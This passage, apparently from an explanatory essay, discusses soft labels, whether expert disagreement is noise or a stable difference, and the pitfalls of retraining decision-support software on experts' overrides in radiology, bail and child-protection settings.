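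The competition used only text, and every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so its results don't show whether software could predict a newly hired radiologist's judgments. When a question has a true answer, a soft label also shouldn't be read as the probability that an answer is correct. If three of five radiologists call a scan suspicious, that doesn't mean the patient has a 60% chance of cancer, because all five could be making the same mistake.

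### Whether the spread is only noise

One objection to soft labels is that they preserve careless mistakes. If two of the five readers of scan B chose "normal" because they were tired, the 0.4 for "normal" is noise, and learning to reproduce it teaches the software nothing about the scan.

A hospital can test whether experts disagree because they judge cases differently or because each is inconsistent. It gives the same experts the same cases some weeks later, without their first answers. Suppose two radiologists disagree with each other on 14 scans in 100. If each also disagrees with her own earlier reading on 10, inconsistency alone could explain most of their disagreement, and only about 4 scans in 100 would point to a lasting difference in how they read scans. If each changed only 2 of her own answers, most of the 14 would reflect such a difference. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement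 in HealthBench* (2026) cites a study by Jackson and co-workers in which the same pathologists interpreted the same breast biopsies at two points in time.

A stable difference may not have a good reason behind it. A radiologist who learned a rule wrongly in training will make the same mistake both times, and the test will count it as a stable difference. A radiologist may also remember an unusual scan from the first time, which makes her look more consistent than she is.

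Asking people to review reasons can catch some of those mistakes. The four annotators for the 2025 competition judged pairs of sentences and wrote 1,933 explanations. In a second round, each of them judged whether every explanation, including their own, was valid. If an annotator rejects her own earlier reason, it was probably a mistake. If she stands by it and her colleagues accept it, the label should be kept even if most people chose another.

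### The dangers of retraining on overrides

If an organisation retrains its software on stored overrides as though they were all corrections, it will also train the software on any overrides that were wrong. In the invented agency, 44 of the 80 overrides were wrong and 36 were improvements.

Those mistakes may also share a pattern. The less accurate bail judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. An algorithm trained on all the judges' overrides would also give those facts too much weight, and it would do so in every case, including those of judges who had not made that mistake.

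Retraining software on experts' overrides can introduce errors even when the overrides are correct. For example, a radiologist may dismiss a mark on a suspicious-looking scan because she knows about a biopsy. Software that learns to call that image normal may then miss a cancer that looks the same in a woman who never had a biopsy. The hospital has to add the biopsy report to the inputs before it retrains the software. In Angelova and colleagues' study, a model that predicted the most accurate judges' decisions from the recorded information alone did clearly worse than the judges themselves.

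Retraining on cases in which experts followed the software is also a problem, because the experts may have accepted its errors. If the software is wrong about 20 scans in 100 and radiologists override it on only 6 of those, the other 14 errors are recorded as the radiologists' final judgements, and retraining on them reinforces the errors. Recommendations do shift decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. First judgements that experts made without seeing the software's answer don't contain errors copied from it, which is another reason to store them.

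Retraining can also permanently remove a minority view. If two of ten caseworkers have worked with a particular community and recognise a danger sign that the other eight miss, a majority vote will label every such case "low risk". The retrained software then shows all ten caseworkers a low score for these cases, and the two have to disagree with the software as well as their colleagues. If they start to give way, the next round of training data will contain even less of what they know.

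*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) offers a partial remedy by learning from both observed outcomes and experts' decisions where these are consistent with one another. In simulations where outcomes were visible only for the cases that people chose to pursue, as happens at a child-protection hotline, the method outperformed the alternatives except in one situation that the researchers had identified as its failure case. At a hotline, it could help with calls that staff never investigate because everyone can see that they are harmless. But experts can also be consistently wrong, like the eight caseworkers who all miss the danger sign.

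It is safer to correct faulty inputs first, then add the facts that experts most often report as missing, and only then retrain, preferably on outcomes. The agency should reserve some cases with known outcomes for testing only, including disputes in which a lone expert turned out to be right. If the new version does better overall but worse on those disputes, it has probably learned to agree with the majority.
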